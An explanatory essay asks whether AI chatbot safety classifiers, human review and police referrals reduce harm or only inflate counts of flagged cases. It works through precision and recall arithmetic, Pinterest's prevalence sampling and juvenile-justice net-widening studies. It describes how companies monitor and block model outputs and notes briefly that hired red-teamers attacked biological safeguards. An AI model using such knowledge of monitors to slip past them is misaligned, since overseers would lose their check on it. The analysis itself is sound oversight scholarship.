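# Do AI safety classifiers and review triggers reduce harm, or only widen the set of flagged cases?

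## What do safety classifiers and review triggers do, and what would count as reducing harm?

AI companies use software to do most of the checking of what people type into their chatbots and what the models write back. A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a conversation or an output is to break a policy or signal danger. When the score passes a threshold the company has chosen, the system creates a record called a flag. Some flags lead directly to a blocked reply. Others go to a human reviewer under a rule called a review trigger. These cases can end with a closed account, a message to a teenager's parents, or a referral, which is a report the company makes on its own initiative to the police or another authority.

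Companies can easily count flags, bans and referrals, and they publish some of the totals. The totals rise when more people plan violence, but they also rise when a company looks harder or in more places, even if the amount of violence stays the same. A company that flags many cases may therefore have prevented a great deal of harm or none at all.

### One conversation, from score to police report

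A hypothetical user spends several evenings telling a chatbot about his grievances against a former employer, then asks how visitors get past the front desk of the company's building.

The classifiers score a user's messages and the model's replies. Older classifiers are small models trained on thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier is never given the written policy and has to infer the rule from the examples. A newer kind is a reasoning model that reads the policy along with the conversation and works out whether the policy applies. This takes more time and computing power, so in areas such as biology and self-harm OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and uses the reasoning model only on what they flag. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computing power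 in some launches.

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a classifier that outside developers can use, includes a sample output for a single frame from a war film. The classifier scores the frame from 0 to 1 in each of thirteen categories, giving it 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and close to 0 for the rest. The output marks "violence" as true, "graphic violence" as false and the frame as flagged. The flag fits the definition of the violence category, which covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, including fiction. The classifier can also flag a model's refusal to help with something harmful if the refusal discusses the harmful thing. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

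People at the company write the policy, choose the threshold, and change both over time. OpenAI says that it often starts with stricter policies when it releases a new model and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. The invented user is a hard case for any setting because a courier might ask the same question about the front desk, and only his conversations on earlier evenings make it worrying. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges this problem and says that the company has made ChatGPT better at recognizing warning signs that build up over long conversations.

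The first response to a flag is automatic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes "response steering", in which a flag causes the system to add instructions to the model's system prompt (the standing directions that come before the user's words) to make the reply safer. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply altogether. A company could also hand the conversation to a different model with tighter limits. In ChatGPT, the typical response is a warning or a blocked reply, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning model in the background to keep the service fast, so some flags come too late to block the answer, though they can still lead to the user losing their account.

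At OpenAI, trained staff then review the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it for closer study or find a violation. Their cases come from other users' reports as well as automatic detection, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. Anthropic restricts access to flagged conversations with its most capable models in the business accounts covered by its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Only a small set of approved reviewers can open these conversations, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do.

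If the reviewers find a serious violation, OpenAI can close all of the user's accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, though the user can appeal. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of those appealed. That rate is a poor guide to how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed.

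For the few cases that go further, OpenAI's staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a date. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert when the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress, but the parents cannot read the conversations.

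Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, examined 27 public documents from six American AI companies to find out who decides to refer a conversation to police. Only OpenAI stated that humans decide. None of the six disclosed which facts in a conversation determine the decision, or said that it tells the user afterwards. They also describe a later stage that company descriptions tend to leave out. Once police have the conversation, prosecutors and courts may use it, and the purpose of using it can shift from preventing harm to punishing the person who wrote it.

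A flag also changes how long Anthropic keeps a conversation. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when a user with a consumer account deletes a chat, the company normally removes it from storage within 30 days. If the automated systems flag the chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The scores can therefore stay on file for years after the text needed to check them has been deleted.

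### How a good classifier produces mostly false flags

Some vocabulary is necessary here. A true case is a conversation that really has the feature the company is looking for.

- **Prevalence** is the share of all conversations that are true cases, whether flagged or not. (One can also count views or users.)
- **Recall** is the share of true cases that the system flags.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the system flags.
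- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are true cases.

People easily confuse the last two, which can differ widely. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,101 |
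| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier finds 900 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations. It also flags one in a thousand harmless conversations, which comes to about 10,000 because there are so many of them. Precision is 900 divided by 10,899, or about 8%. A reviewer who opened these flags at random would find about eleven harmless conversations for every dangerous one.

In general, with prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

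precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Precision therefore depends on how common dangerous conversations are, as well as on the classifier. When 1 in 100 conversations is dangerous, the same classifier's precision rises to about 90%.

This affects how to read the figures that companies publish. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a safety report on a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks, gives test results for two classifiers that work in sequence against biological weapons. The first picks out anything to do with biology. OpenAI set its threshold for a recall of at least 95%, and on a sample built to resemble real traffic it had a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737. Even a correct flag at this stage may be harmless, such as a homework question. The second classifier looks for dangerous assistance within what the first flags. It had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647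 on a set of deliberately difficult examples, which included past attacks that an earlier version had missed. Live traffic surely contains a far smaller share of dangerous requests, which would lower precision, but it also contains many easy cases, which would raise it. The published figure doesn't show which effect is larger.

OpenAI says that it chose high recall at the expense of precision and that the system will sometimes block safe uses. The reasoning is easy to follow for biological weapons, because a missed case might contribute to a great many deaths, while a false flag denies a student an answer. The reasoning gets weaker as the response to a flag becomes more severe. A threshold that is sensible for withholding a paragraph could be reckless for calling the police, which is presumably why companies have people review flagged cases before making that call.

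### Three reasons for a rising count

Suppose the service in the example reports more flags this year than last. There may be more harm in the world, so more dangerous conversations reach the service. The number of dangerous conversations may be the same, with the classifier catching a larger share of them. Or the system may be flagging more harmless conversations.

In the invented example, these causes affect the total unequally. If the number of dangerous conversations doubles to 2,000, flags rise from 10,899 to 11,798, or about 8%. If recall improves from 90% to 99%, they rise by less than 1%. If the false positive rate goes from 0.1% to 0.2%, which a slightly lower threshold could cause, they rise by 92%. When dangerous conversations are rare, the total depends mostly on how many harmless ones are flagged. Someone watching only the total could miss a doubling in dangerous conversations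 and mistake a small threshold change for a crisis. In practice, the causes also overlap, since lowering a threshold usually flags more dangerous and more harmless conversations, and a service that gains users will gain flags even if nothing else changes.

Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material have the same ambiguity. It reported 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half, about eight times as many. Its description of its methods for the first half mentioned only hash-matching, which compares an uploaded file with a database of known images. The description for the second half added classifiers, which can detect images that are not in any database. Wider detection probably explains part of the increase, but more users or more offending could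 also have contributed, and Anthropic gave no breakdown. Better detection alone might be very valuable, but it would not show whether children were safer. Correcting such counts for classifier error is partly possible, but it requires more information than a total.

### Detection is not yet prevention

Even if classifiers and review triggers made no errors, the number of flags would measure only how many cases they detected. Whether they prevented harm depends on what happened after those cases were flagged.

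To test its enforcement, OpenAI spent two days sending traffic from specialists it had hired to attack the ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards through its ordinary enforcement process. Every active tester ended up in the high-risk review queue, and staff banned the accounts. Detection was perfect, but it prevented no biological attack because the testers did not intend to make a weapon.

With real users, a correct flag can come before a harm that happens anyway. Cheon and colleagues recount that in June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence, and that its owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February. A flag may also concern a person who would never have acted. Many people write down violent thoughts without acting on them, and when a company steps in, nobody can observe what the person would have done otherwise.

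That unobserved alternative, called the counterfactual, is what would have happened to the same cases without the flag or the response to it. Suppose that 9 of the invented service's 900 correctly flagged conversations would have ended in an injury if the company had done nothing, and that its response prevents 3 of those injuries. The service's records would show the 900 correct detections but not the 3 prevented injuries. Estimating how many injuries were prevented requires an external outcome, meaning a measure of harm recorded independently of the flagging system, such as injuries, deaths or crimes, and a credible way of estimating what that measure would have been without the intervention. Anthropic monitors the prevalence of particular harms across its traffic, beyond single prompts and accounts, and this is a better guide than the number of bans. But it covers only conduct on Anthropic's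 service, and a fall there could mean that the people concerned have gone elsewhere.

So the test for any of these measures has three parts:

net reduction in harm = harm prevented − harm moved elsewhere − harm done to people flagged

Each term is a difference from what would have happened otherwise. The middle term, displacement, is the movement of a blocked or banned user to another account, model or service. OpenAI searches for new accounts opened by people it has banned, which makes sense only if some of them come back, but it looks only on its own services. If a user gets the same instructions from a competitor ten minutes later, the block has prevented very little.

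The last term ranges from small problems, such as the safe requests that OpenAI admits to blocking, to lost accounts and police investigations of people who had only been venting. It should also include effects on people who are never flagged. Cheon and colleagues argue that users who do not know what triggers a referral may say less even when they need help. They draw an analogy with government surveillance, citing evidence such as the fall in views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after the Snowden revelations, so the effect is plausible for chatbots but its size is unknown.

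The subtraction is inexact because there is no agreed unit for weighing an averted injury against a thousand wrongly blocked questions. People who agree on every fact could still disagree about where to set a threshold. But under this test, a flag does not count as a benefit in itself.

Safety classifiers and review triggers can fail to reduce harm through what criminologists call net-widening, in which a control system grows to take in people it would otherwise have left alone. If a company kept lowering its thresholds, its flags, bans and referrals could rise every year while injuries and deaths stayed level. The system would then burden more people without reducing harm.

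## What does a count of flagged cases measure?

A total of flags adds together the dangerous conversations that a classifier catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. If *N* is the number of conversations, *p* the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

flags = *N* × [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations lowers its threshold, which raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

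| Setting | Dangerous conversations | Dangerous and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |
| Lower threshold | 1,000 | 950 | 29,997 | 30,947 |
| Lower threshold, prevalence halved | 500 | 475 | 29,999 | 30,474 |

The lower threshold nearly triples the number of flags, although the number of dangerous conversations stays the same. It catches 50 more dangerous conversations and adds about 400 harmless flags for each one. If the prevalence of dangerous conversations then halves, the total number of flags barely changes and is still 180% above the original figure.

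The number of flags can also fall while a company catches just as much harmful material. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images than the existing tool and found about the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Each flag was therefore about twice as likely to be correct. Human reviewers confirmed 72% of the new classifier's flags in a test on images from live traffic, as El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reported. If the two results come from comparable images, roughly 37% of the old tool's flags were correct. A company that switched tools would report a large drop in flags even if the amount of child abuse stayed the same.

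### Why reviewing the flags leaves recall unknown

Suppose staff at the invented service carefully review all 10,899 of the original flags and find that 900 are dangerous. They now know the precision, and they can estimate the false positive rate well by dividing about 10,000 false flags by about 10 million conversations. But they still don't know the recall, because they would see the same flags whether those 900 conversations were 90% of 1,000 dangerous ones, 10% of 9,000 or 1% of 90,000.

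Diagnostic tests have the same problem when doctors do a confirming examination only on patients who tested positive, and medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. If the service calculated recall from its reviewed cases alone, it would get 100%, because reviewers never saw the dangerous conversations that the classifier missed.

OpenAI uses hash-matching to find known images of child sexual abuse and a classifier to find new ones. If reviewers saw only what these tools flagged, they could not tell how much the tools missed. Similarly, if reviewers compared OpenAI's two image classifiers by checking every image that either one flagged, they could learn which found more, but they would not see the images that both missed.

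On a social network, user reports fill a little of the gap in a count of flagged cases, because people can report what others post. They help much less with a chatbot, since a person planning an attack in a private conversation is unlikely to report it.

The most direct way to estimate how many dangerous conversations were missed is to review a random sample of the unflagged ones. In the example, 100 dangerous conversations remain among 9,989,101 unflagged ones, or about 1 in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none of them. A statistical rule of thumb is that finding no cases in a random sample of size *n* gives about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Here that allows for up to 3,000 missed conversations, so recall could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. The service would have to review about a million unflagged conversations to find ten dangerous ones.

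A company can improve on sampling all cases equally by sampling more heavily where it expects to find true cases, as long as it records how much more heavily it sampled there. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has built a measurement system based on this idea.

### How Pinterest estimates prevalence

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year to estimate the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. Because the estimate is based on views, a violating image that a million people saw raises it far more than one nobody opened.

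The system starts with every item that received at least one view that day and gives it a sampling weight. In Pinterest's standard setup, the weight is

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from the same kind of model that Pinterest uses for enforcement. The small constant gives even an item with a score near zero some chance of selection. An item with no score is assigned a typical score. The system then draws a random sample in which each item's chance of selection depends on its weight. The sample size varies by policy, typically from 10,000 to 100,000 items a day.

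Without correction, this sample would greatly overstate the amount of violating content. Pinterest corrects for this by dividing each sampled item's views by its probability of selection. Suppose two images have the same number of views, but one has a risk score 30 times as high, which makes it about 30 times as likely to be sampled. If both are sampled, the low-risk image counts about 30 times as much. The estimated prevalence is the reweighted total for violating items divided by the reweighted total for all sampled items.

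This lets Pinterest use a classifier to find likely violations without letting the classifier's scores determine the estimate of how common violations are. Over a year of daily runs, samples weighted by both views and risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples weighted by views alone. With more violating items in the sample, Pinterest gets a more precise estimate from the same number of labels.

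Weighting the sample too heavily by risk score can make the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues let the risk score dominate the weights in a simulation, a fifth of the sample was violating, but the margin of error was almost three times as wide as in the standard setup. A few low-risk items had such small chances of selection that each one shifted the estimate substantially when it was selected.

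In a simulation where the risk model had become worse at telling violations from harmless content, the margin of error grew by as much as 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. A count of flags, by contrast, changes directly when the classifier changes.

Pinterest uses a large language model to decide which sampled items break the policy. The model receives each item with a written policy that experts have reviewed, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence rating. Before using a new setup, Pinterest compares the setup's measurements with the majority vote of three human reviewers and tests it on a "gold set" of examples labeled by policy experts. Afterwards, Pinterest has people check a random part of the daily sample, using the same selection probabilities, and keeps testing the model on new expert-labeled examples.

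These checks matter because replacing one model with another could sharply change the measured prevalence even if users saw the same content. In one policy area, two leading models' recall differed by 18 percentage points on the same examples.

### Correcting for the labeler's mistakes

The language model that labels the sample has its own recall and false positive rate, so its errors affect prevalence in the same way that a classifier's errors affect flags. If *m* is the measured prevalence, then

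*m* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Dobi and colleagues work through a case in which true prevalence is 0.1%, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is also 0.1%. Out of a million views, 1,000 go to violating content, and the labeler identifies 900 of them. It also mislabels about 999 of the 999,000 harmless views. More than half of the measured positives are therefore false, and the measured prevalence of 0.19% is about 90% too high. The overestimate is this large because the false positive rate, though low, equals the prevalence Pinterest is trying to measure.

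Poor recall distorts the estimate less than false positives do. If the labeler missed half of the violations and made no false positives, measured prevalence would be half the true figure, however rare the violations were. With false positives, the relative error grows without limit as violations become rarer, because mistakes make up a larger share of the positives. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to reduce false positives first, within limits on how much recall it will give up. It also doesn't trust an unexpected rise in measured prevalence until staff have relabeled the sample and experts have checked the items that most influence the result.

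The correction works when the error rates are known. The invented service flags 0.10899% of its conversations at the original threshold. Subtracting the false positive rate of 0.1% and dividing by 0.899 gives a prevalence of 0.01%, which matches the example's 1,000 dangerous conversations.

But a tiny error in *f* makes the estimate useless. If the service believed its false positive rate was 0.09%, it would estimate about 2,100 dangerous conversations, and if it believed the rate was 0.11%, it would estimate fewer than zero. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, it would have to check roughly 380,000 harmless conversations. When a danger is rare, most of the work of measuring its prevalence is checking harmless conversations.

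Pinterest usually uses the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change it wants to detect. This is sensible for a company tracking its own trends, since it can detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 6.5% in typical setups. Outsiders can't track these trends for sensitive policies, because Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence levels confidential.

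The system also measures violations of a written policy, which is narrower than harm. Pinterest's experts usually find that the labeler's false positives are borderline cases under the policy. If Pinterest made the policy stricter or looser, prevalence would change even if users saw the same images. A fall in prevalence after a new safeguard does not by itself prove that the safeguard caused it.

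A chatbot company that copied this method would face further difficulties. An expert can usually tell from an image whether it breaks a policy, but may not be able to tell from a transcript whether its author means to hurt anyone. The company would also have to examine private conversations that nothing had flagged. Pinterest has a language model do most of the labeling and never uses the labels to act against content or users. A chatbot company could adopt the same rule, but it would have to decide what to do if a random sample contained a credible plan to kill someone. Ignoring the plan would be hard to defend, but acting on it would make the measurement program also a new form of surveillance.

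### What the published figures are good for

Companies and regulators publish several kinds of figures about these systems, and people tend to read all of them as measures of safety.

| Figure | What it is good for | What can change it while harm stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flags, reports or bans | Planning staff, checking that a company acts | User numbers, thresholds, staffing, legal duties, counting rules |
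| Precision | Judging how many flags are mistaken | The threshold, reviewers' standards |
| Recall and false positive rate | Comparing classifiers, correcting counts | The mix of cases in the test |
| Prevalence | Following how common violations are on one service | The policy's wording, the labeler, users moving elsewhere |
| Share of undesired responses | Comparing how models reply | The company's standards, the difficulty of the conversations |
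| External outcomes | Finding out whether harm fell | Changes in how authorities record harm |

#### Reports to the child-protection clearinghouse

OpenAI's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) show how hard it is to interpret a total. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the center's CyberTipline, and the center passes reports on to police.

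| Period | OpenAI's CyberTipline reports |
|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 |

The number rose about 79-fold in the first year and by another 69% in the second. WIRED's article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) included the company's explanation for the first increase. OpenAI had invested late in 2024 in its capacity to review and act on reports, had added more places in its products where people could upload images, and had gained users. In the formula, more users and uploads raise *N*, and more review capacity raises the share of true cases that end in a report. These changes could increase the count even if no user became more likely to offend, though the explanation does not rule out that some did. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no reason for the increase in 2026.

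Nobody can turn OpenAI's 126,597 reports into a number of offenders or of children at risk. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image, and it sends supplementary reports when it has more information about the worst cases. It also reports requests for abusive material as well as uploads, so the total can include both a photograph of a real child and a request that the model refused. The reports should still be much more accurate than raw flags, since they come at the end of a process for identifying abuse.

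A change in the law can change the number of flagged cases, just as a change in a threshold can. In 2024 the REPORT Act required companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase directly to the act and says it is beginning to get a more realistic picture of the problem. If NCMEC is right, the earlier count was far too low, and the rise is mostly trafficking that platforms had not been reporting before.

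The center's reports involving generative AI are harder to interpret. They rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* treats this rise as a sign of growing misuse. OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold over the same period, and the company attributed part of that increase to better review. Misuse may well have grown too, but the 64-fold rise in the center's reports is weak evidence that abuse grew by anything close to that much.

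#### Estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of the users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that comes to about 1.2 million people.

An estimate like this is more useful than a count of flags because it has a denominator, so growth in users does not automatically raise it. But it is still very sensitive to error. If the method found 90% of the people in crisis and wrongly included 0.1% of everyone else, the true number would be about 445,000. If it found only half of them and wrongly included no one, the true number would be 2.4 million. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for such rare conversations, and that its estimates might change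 materially.

Even a perfect estimate would mainly measure how many ChatGPT users need help. Many of those people would have been in crisis even if they had never used the chatbot, and the estimate cannot measure whether talking to it made things better or worse. It would still help a company decide how many specialists to hire or how carefully to test a model's replies.

OpenAI also estimated that, in live traffic, an updated model's replies fell short of the company's standards for suicide and self-harm 65% less often. In a separate test on difficult conversations, clinicians found 52% fewer "undesired" answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time, so the result depends a good deal on who does the judging.

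A test that gives two models the same conversations is reasonably good evidence that one of them replies better. It measures how the system responds to the person, not just whether it detects a risk, but it doesn't measure what happens to the person afterwards. A response can meet every clinical standard and have no effect, and OpenAI's figures do not include later suicide attempts or deaths.

#### What regulators ask for

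The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer than most laws to requiring the numbers used in the formula. Article 15 requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation, but it does not specify which error rate. A company could report only the share of its removals that were mistaken, which doesn't measure the violations it missed. If it relied on successful appeals to count mistakes, it would also omit those that users never challenged, as Anthropic's reversal figures do.

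OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how the company counts enforcement actions and user complaints, but it contains no error rates and refers readers to the accompanying spreadsheets for data. If staff remove a piece of content and close the user's account, OpenAI records two actions. It files warnings in the same category as suspensions. It records complaints under the violation the user alleged, even when reviewers found a different violation or none. OpenAI cautions that the data may not be comparable between services or years.

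Such rules make some comparisons meaningless. A company that starts warning people before it suspends them would appear to suspend more users. A company that closes an account without separately removing the content would seem to do less than one that does both.

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires less. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they sent a user a message directing them to a crisis service. The law calls these messages referrals, but they go to the user, not the police. Operators must also describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts.

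The count will help officials see whether operators are using those procedures. An operator with millions of users and very few crisis messages would need to explain the low number. But a high number could mean that many users were in distress, that the chatbot recognized distress well, or that it showed a hotline number to many users who were not in distress. Officials will not learn from the count whether anyone called the hotline. Counts of referrals to police have the same limits.

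#### The case for publishing counts anyway

A count of flagged cases is a good measure of reviewers' workload. Reviewers have to open every flag, including the false ones, so a company that expects 30,000 flags needs about three times the staff of one that expects 10,000. NCMEC and the police forces that receive its reports have to plan the same way. Thorn, a nonprofit that makes tools for detecting child abuse material, says in its *2026 mid-year update* (2026) that its metrics show the scale of its work but do not capture everything.

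Counts also help outsiders hold companies to account. Outsiders can see from them that a company has begun to comply with a new law or has suddenly stopped reporting. A very low count can also be a sign that a company is missing abuse. OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 a year later, after it expanded its capacity. It seems likely that a lot of abuse had gone unreported when the count was low, though the low count might have looked reassuring then. Outsiders would have had no reason to ask about this without the published totals.

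Companies could make these totals much more informative with little extra work. If a classifier, its threshold and its error rates stay the same, a change in the share of conversations flagged reflects a change in prevalence. When Pinterest updates its risk model, it already runs the old and new versions side by side to check that their estimates agree. A chatbot company that changes its threshold could likewise apply both the old and new thresholds to that month's conversations and publish both totals. In the invented example, readers would see 10,899 and 30,947 for the same conversations and could tell how much of the increase came from the new threshold.

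## What is net-widening, and how was it tested in criminal justice?

If a company publishes its totals at both the old and the new threshold, readers can tell how many cases the change added, but not what would have happened to those people if the company had left them alone. American criminologists had the same problem in the 1970s, when they tried to find out whether programs meant to keep young people out of court were working.

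Critics of the juvenile courts had complained for years that the courts were overloaded, ignored children's legal rights and made some children worse. Labeling theory offered a reason why courts might make children worse. Once a court has declared a boy delinquent, the police watch him more closely, other people treat him as a delinquent, and he may come to see himself as one. In 1967 a presidential commission recommended formal proceedings only as a last resort, and in 1974 Congress made diversion national policy. Diversion meant sending a young person to counseling, a mentor or community service instead of a judge, or sending him home.

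Researchers soon suspected that many of the young people in these programs would never have gone to court. Saul (1981) reviewed the early evidence in *Do Juvenile Diversion Programs Widen the Net of Social Control?* In one study of 35 police diversion programs, the criminologist Malcolm Klein and his colleagues asked officers which children they preferred to send. The officers favored young, cooperative children with minor offenses and few earlier ones, who were unlikely to be arrested again. Before the programs existed, officers would have let most such children go with a warning.

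*Widening the Net in Juvenile Justice and the Dangers of Prevention*, a 2001 paper from CJCJ, an American advocacy group that runs its own diversion programs, illustrates net-widening with a hypothetical court that normally handles 1,000 youths. A true diversion program takes 300 of them and leaves the court with 700. If the program instead takes 300 youths from outside the original 1,000, the court still handles 1,000 and the system as a whole handles 1,300.

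Saul collected several explanations for why net-widening kept happening. Officials like to keep some control over the people they let go. Staff who sincerely want to help children before they get into worse trouble widen the net by turning a program for diverting offenders into one for preventing offenses. Agencies also need caseloads to justify their budgets, and some funders paid by the number of client contacts.

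In 1981 James Austin and Barry Krisberg argued that justice agencies had turned one reform after another into "wider, stronger, and different nets". The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the image in 1985, and *Timely Intervention or Trapping Minnows?*, a study of Australian programs for drug offenders, uses his version. Wider nets bring more people into the system. Denser nets subject people to more intensive intervention. Different nets are new services that add to the existing ones they were supposed to replace. A program can do any of these without the others, so counting only the number of people in the system can miss an increase in how intensively they are treated.

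### Four tests of one program

To show net-widening, a researcher has to estimate what the court or the police would have decided without the program. Saul's master's thesis is unusually informative because he estimated this in four ways for a single program.

The program took youths from a juvenile court in the American Midwest. At a preliminary hearing, a court official called an intake referee could send it youths who had admitted the offense and whose cases the court would not otherwise have dismissed. The program then chose at random which of them to accept. Those accepted spent six to eight hours a week for 18 weeks with a trained volunteer, usually a college student. The others formed a control group and went back to the referee, who decided their cases as usual.

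The simplest test was to see what happened to the control group. In another test, Saul randomly sampled 253 other cases from the court's files and identified the features, such as the youth's plea and the parents' comments, that best separated cases that went to a formal hearing from those that didn't. He then used those features to predict what the court would have done with each youth sent to the program. He also used a questionnaire on which referees had stated what they would recommend for each youth if the program did not take him.

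| Evidence | Formal hearing | Informal probation or 30-day adjournment | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on 60 control cases | 25% | 38% | 37% |
| Prediction for 248 program cases | 27% | 57% | 17% |
| Referees' statements on 180 program cases | 33% | 58% | 8% |

Each method has a weakness. A referee may have been lenient with a youth whom the program had just turned away, which would make the control group's results too mild. The statistical model classified 76% of cases correctly, but Saul tested it on the same cases he had used to build it, so it was probably less accurate on new ones. The program's staff read the questionnaires, and the referees knew that the staff wanted serious cases. The last two groups of youths had no control group, so a referee could write "formal" without having to follow through. In those groups, 50% or more of the answers were "formal", compared with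 20% to 39% earlier.

The control group and the questionnaires are biased in opposite directions, but the estimates of true diversion still fall between a quarter and a third, which is fairly strong evidence about this program.

Saul's remaining test compared the whole court before and after the program began. The share of cases that went to a formal hearing fell from 57% to 53%. He reported the drop as statistically insignificant, but with 4,371 cases before and 2,565 after, a drop of that size would be significant on a standard test. The program probably did not cause it, though. Within a year of the program's start, the court stopped accepting most cases of conduct that is illegal only for minors, such as running away, and it had sent 72% of those cases to a formal hearing. Among the other cases in Saul's sample, the share that went to a formal hearing rose slightly. The program also handled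 only about a tenth of the court's caseload, so even perfect diversion could have lowered the share by only about ten percentage points, and court-wide totals might not show whether such a small program widened the net.

How much net-widening Saul found depends on whether one counts the youths in the middle column. The youths whom the court would have dismissed, somewhere between 8% and 37%, are clear cases of net-widening. Most of the larger group, in the middle column, would have had their hearings postponed for 30 days and then gone free, often with little or no supervision in between. The program instead gave them more than 100 hours with a volunteer. They were already in the net, but in Cohen's terms it became denser for them. This happened even though the program's designers had set out to avoid net-widening and had written a rule against taking cases that the court would dismiss.

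A California study of nine programs, which Saul also reviewed, found that about half of the participants would have gone no further into the justice system without the programs. Another California program worked with whole families, so it brought in siblings who had done nothing wrong. It raised the number of young people under some form of control by 2.4% counting only the offenders, or by 32% counting siblings too, assuming each offender had two.

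### Where diversion replaced court

Net-widening is common but not inevitable. In *Net Widening?*, Esbensen (1984) counted how many young people the police arrested, how many the police and prosecutors diverted, and how many reached court at three sites of a national evaluation. At two sites, fewer young people entered and stayed in the system after diversion began. At the third, more stayed in it, which Esbensen attributed to an unrelated policy change. He may be right, but a policy change could just as easily cause a decrease, so before-and-after comparisons that show a decrease need the same scrutiny.

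*Net-widening and the diversion of young people from court* (Prichard, 2010) uses over 50,000 police records from Tasmania, covering 1991 to 2002. Prichard added court appearances to cautions and other forms of diversion, since the total should rise if diversion only takes in new people. Court appearances fell markedly, diversions rose by a corresponding amount, and he found no evidence of net-widening. This is much better evidence that diversion replaced court appearances than a rise in diversions alone would be, though a stable total could still hide some widening if fewer young people were offending. Detention orders also increased significantly over the same years, so the system became harsher for some young people even though it did not appear to widen.

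In a newer form of diversion, police officers make the decision on the street. American civil citation laws let them issue a citation that requires a young person to admit guilt and report to a program. Mears, Kuch and Greenwald (2016), in *Juvenile Court and Contemporary Diversion*, see a considerable risk of net-widening. About 80% of police encounters with young people end without an arrest or a case in juvenile court. Citing people who would have been arrested narrows the net, but officers meet far more people they would have let go, and citing them widens it. Nadel, Pesta and colleagues examined the question in *Civil Citation: Diversion or Net Widening?* (2018). It can't be settled by counting citations, because the count would be the same whether each citation replaced an arrest or a warning.

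Entering a program can also lead a person deeper into the system. CJCJ describes an evaluation of 11 California programs in which half of the participants later faced more intensive intervention, usually because they had not met conditions they had accepted "voluntarily". Some had to admit guilt to enter. A youth whom the police would otherwise have sent home could therefore be penalized for not meeting the program's conditions.

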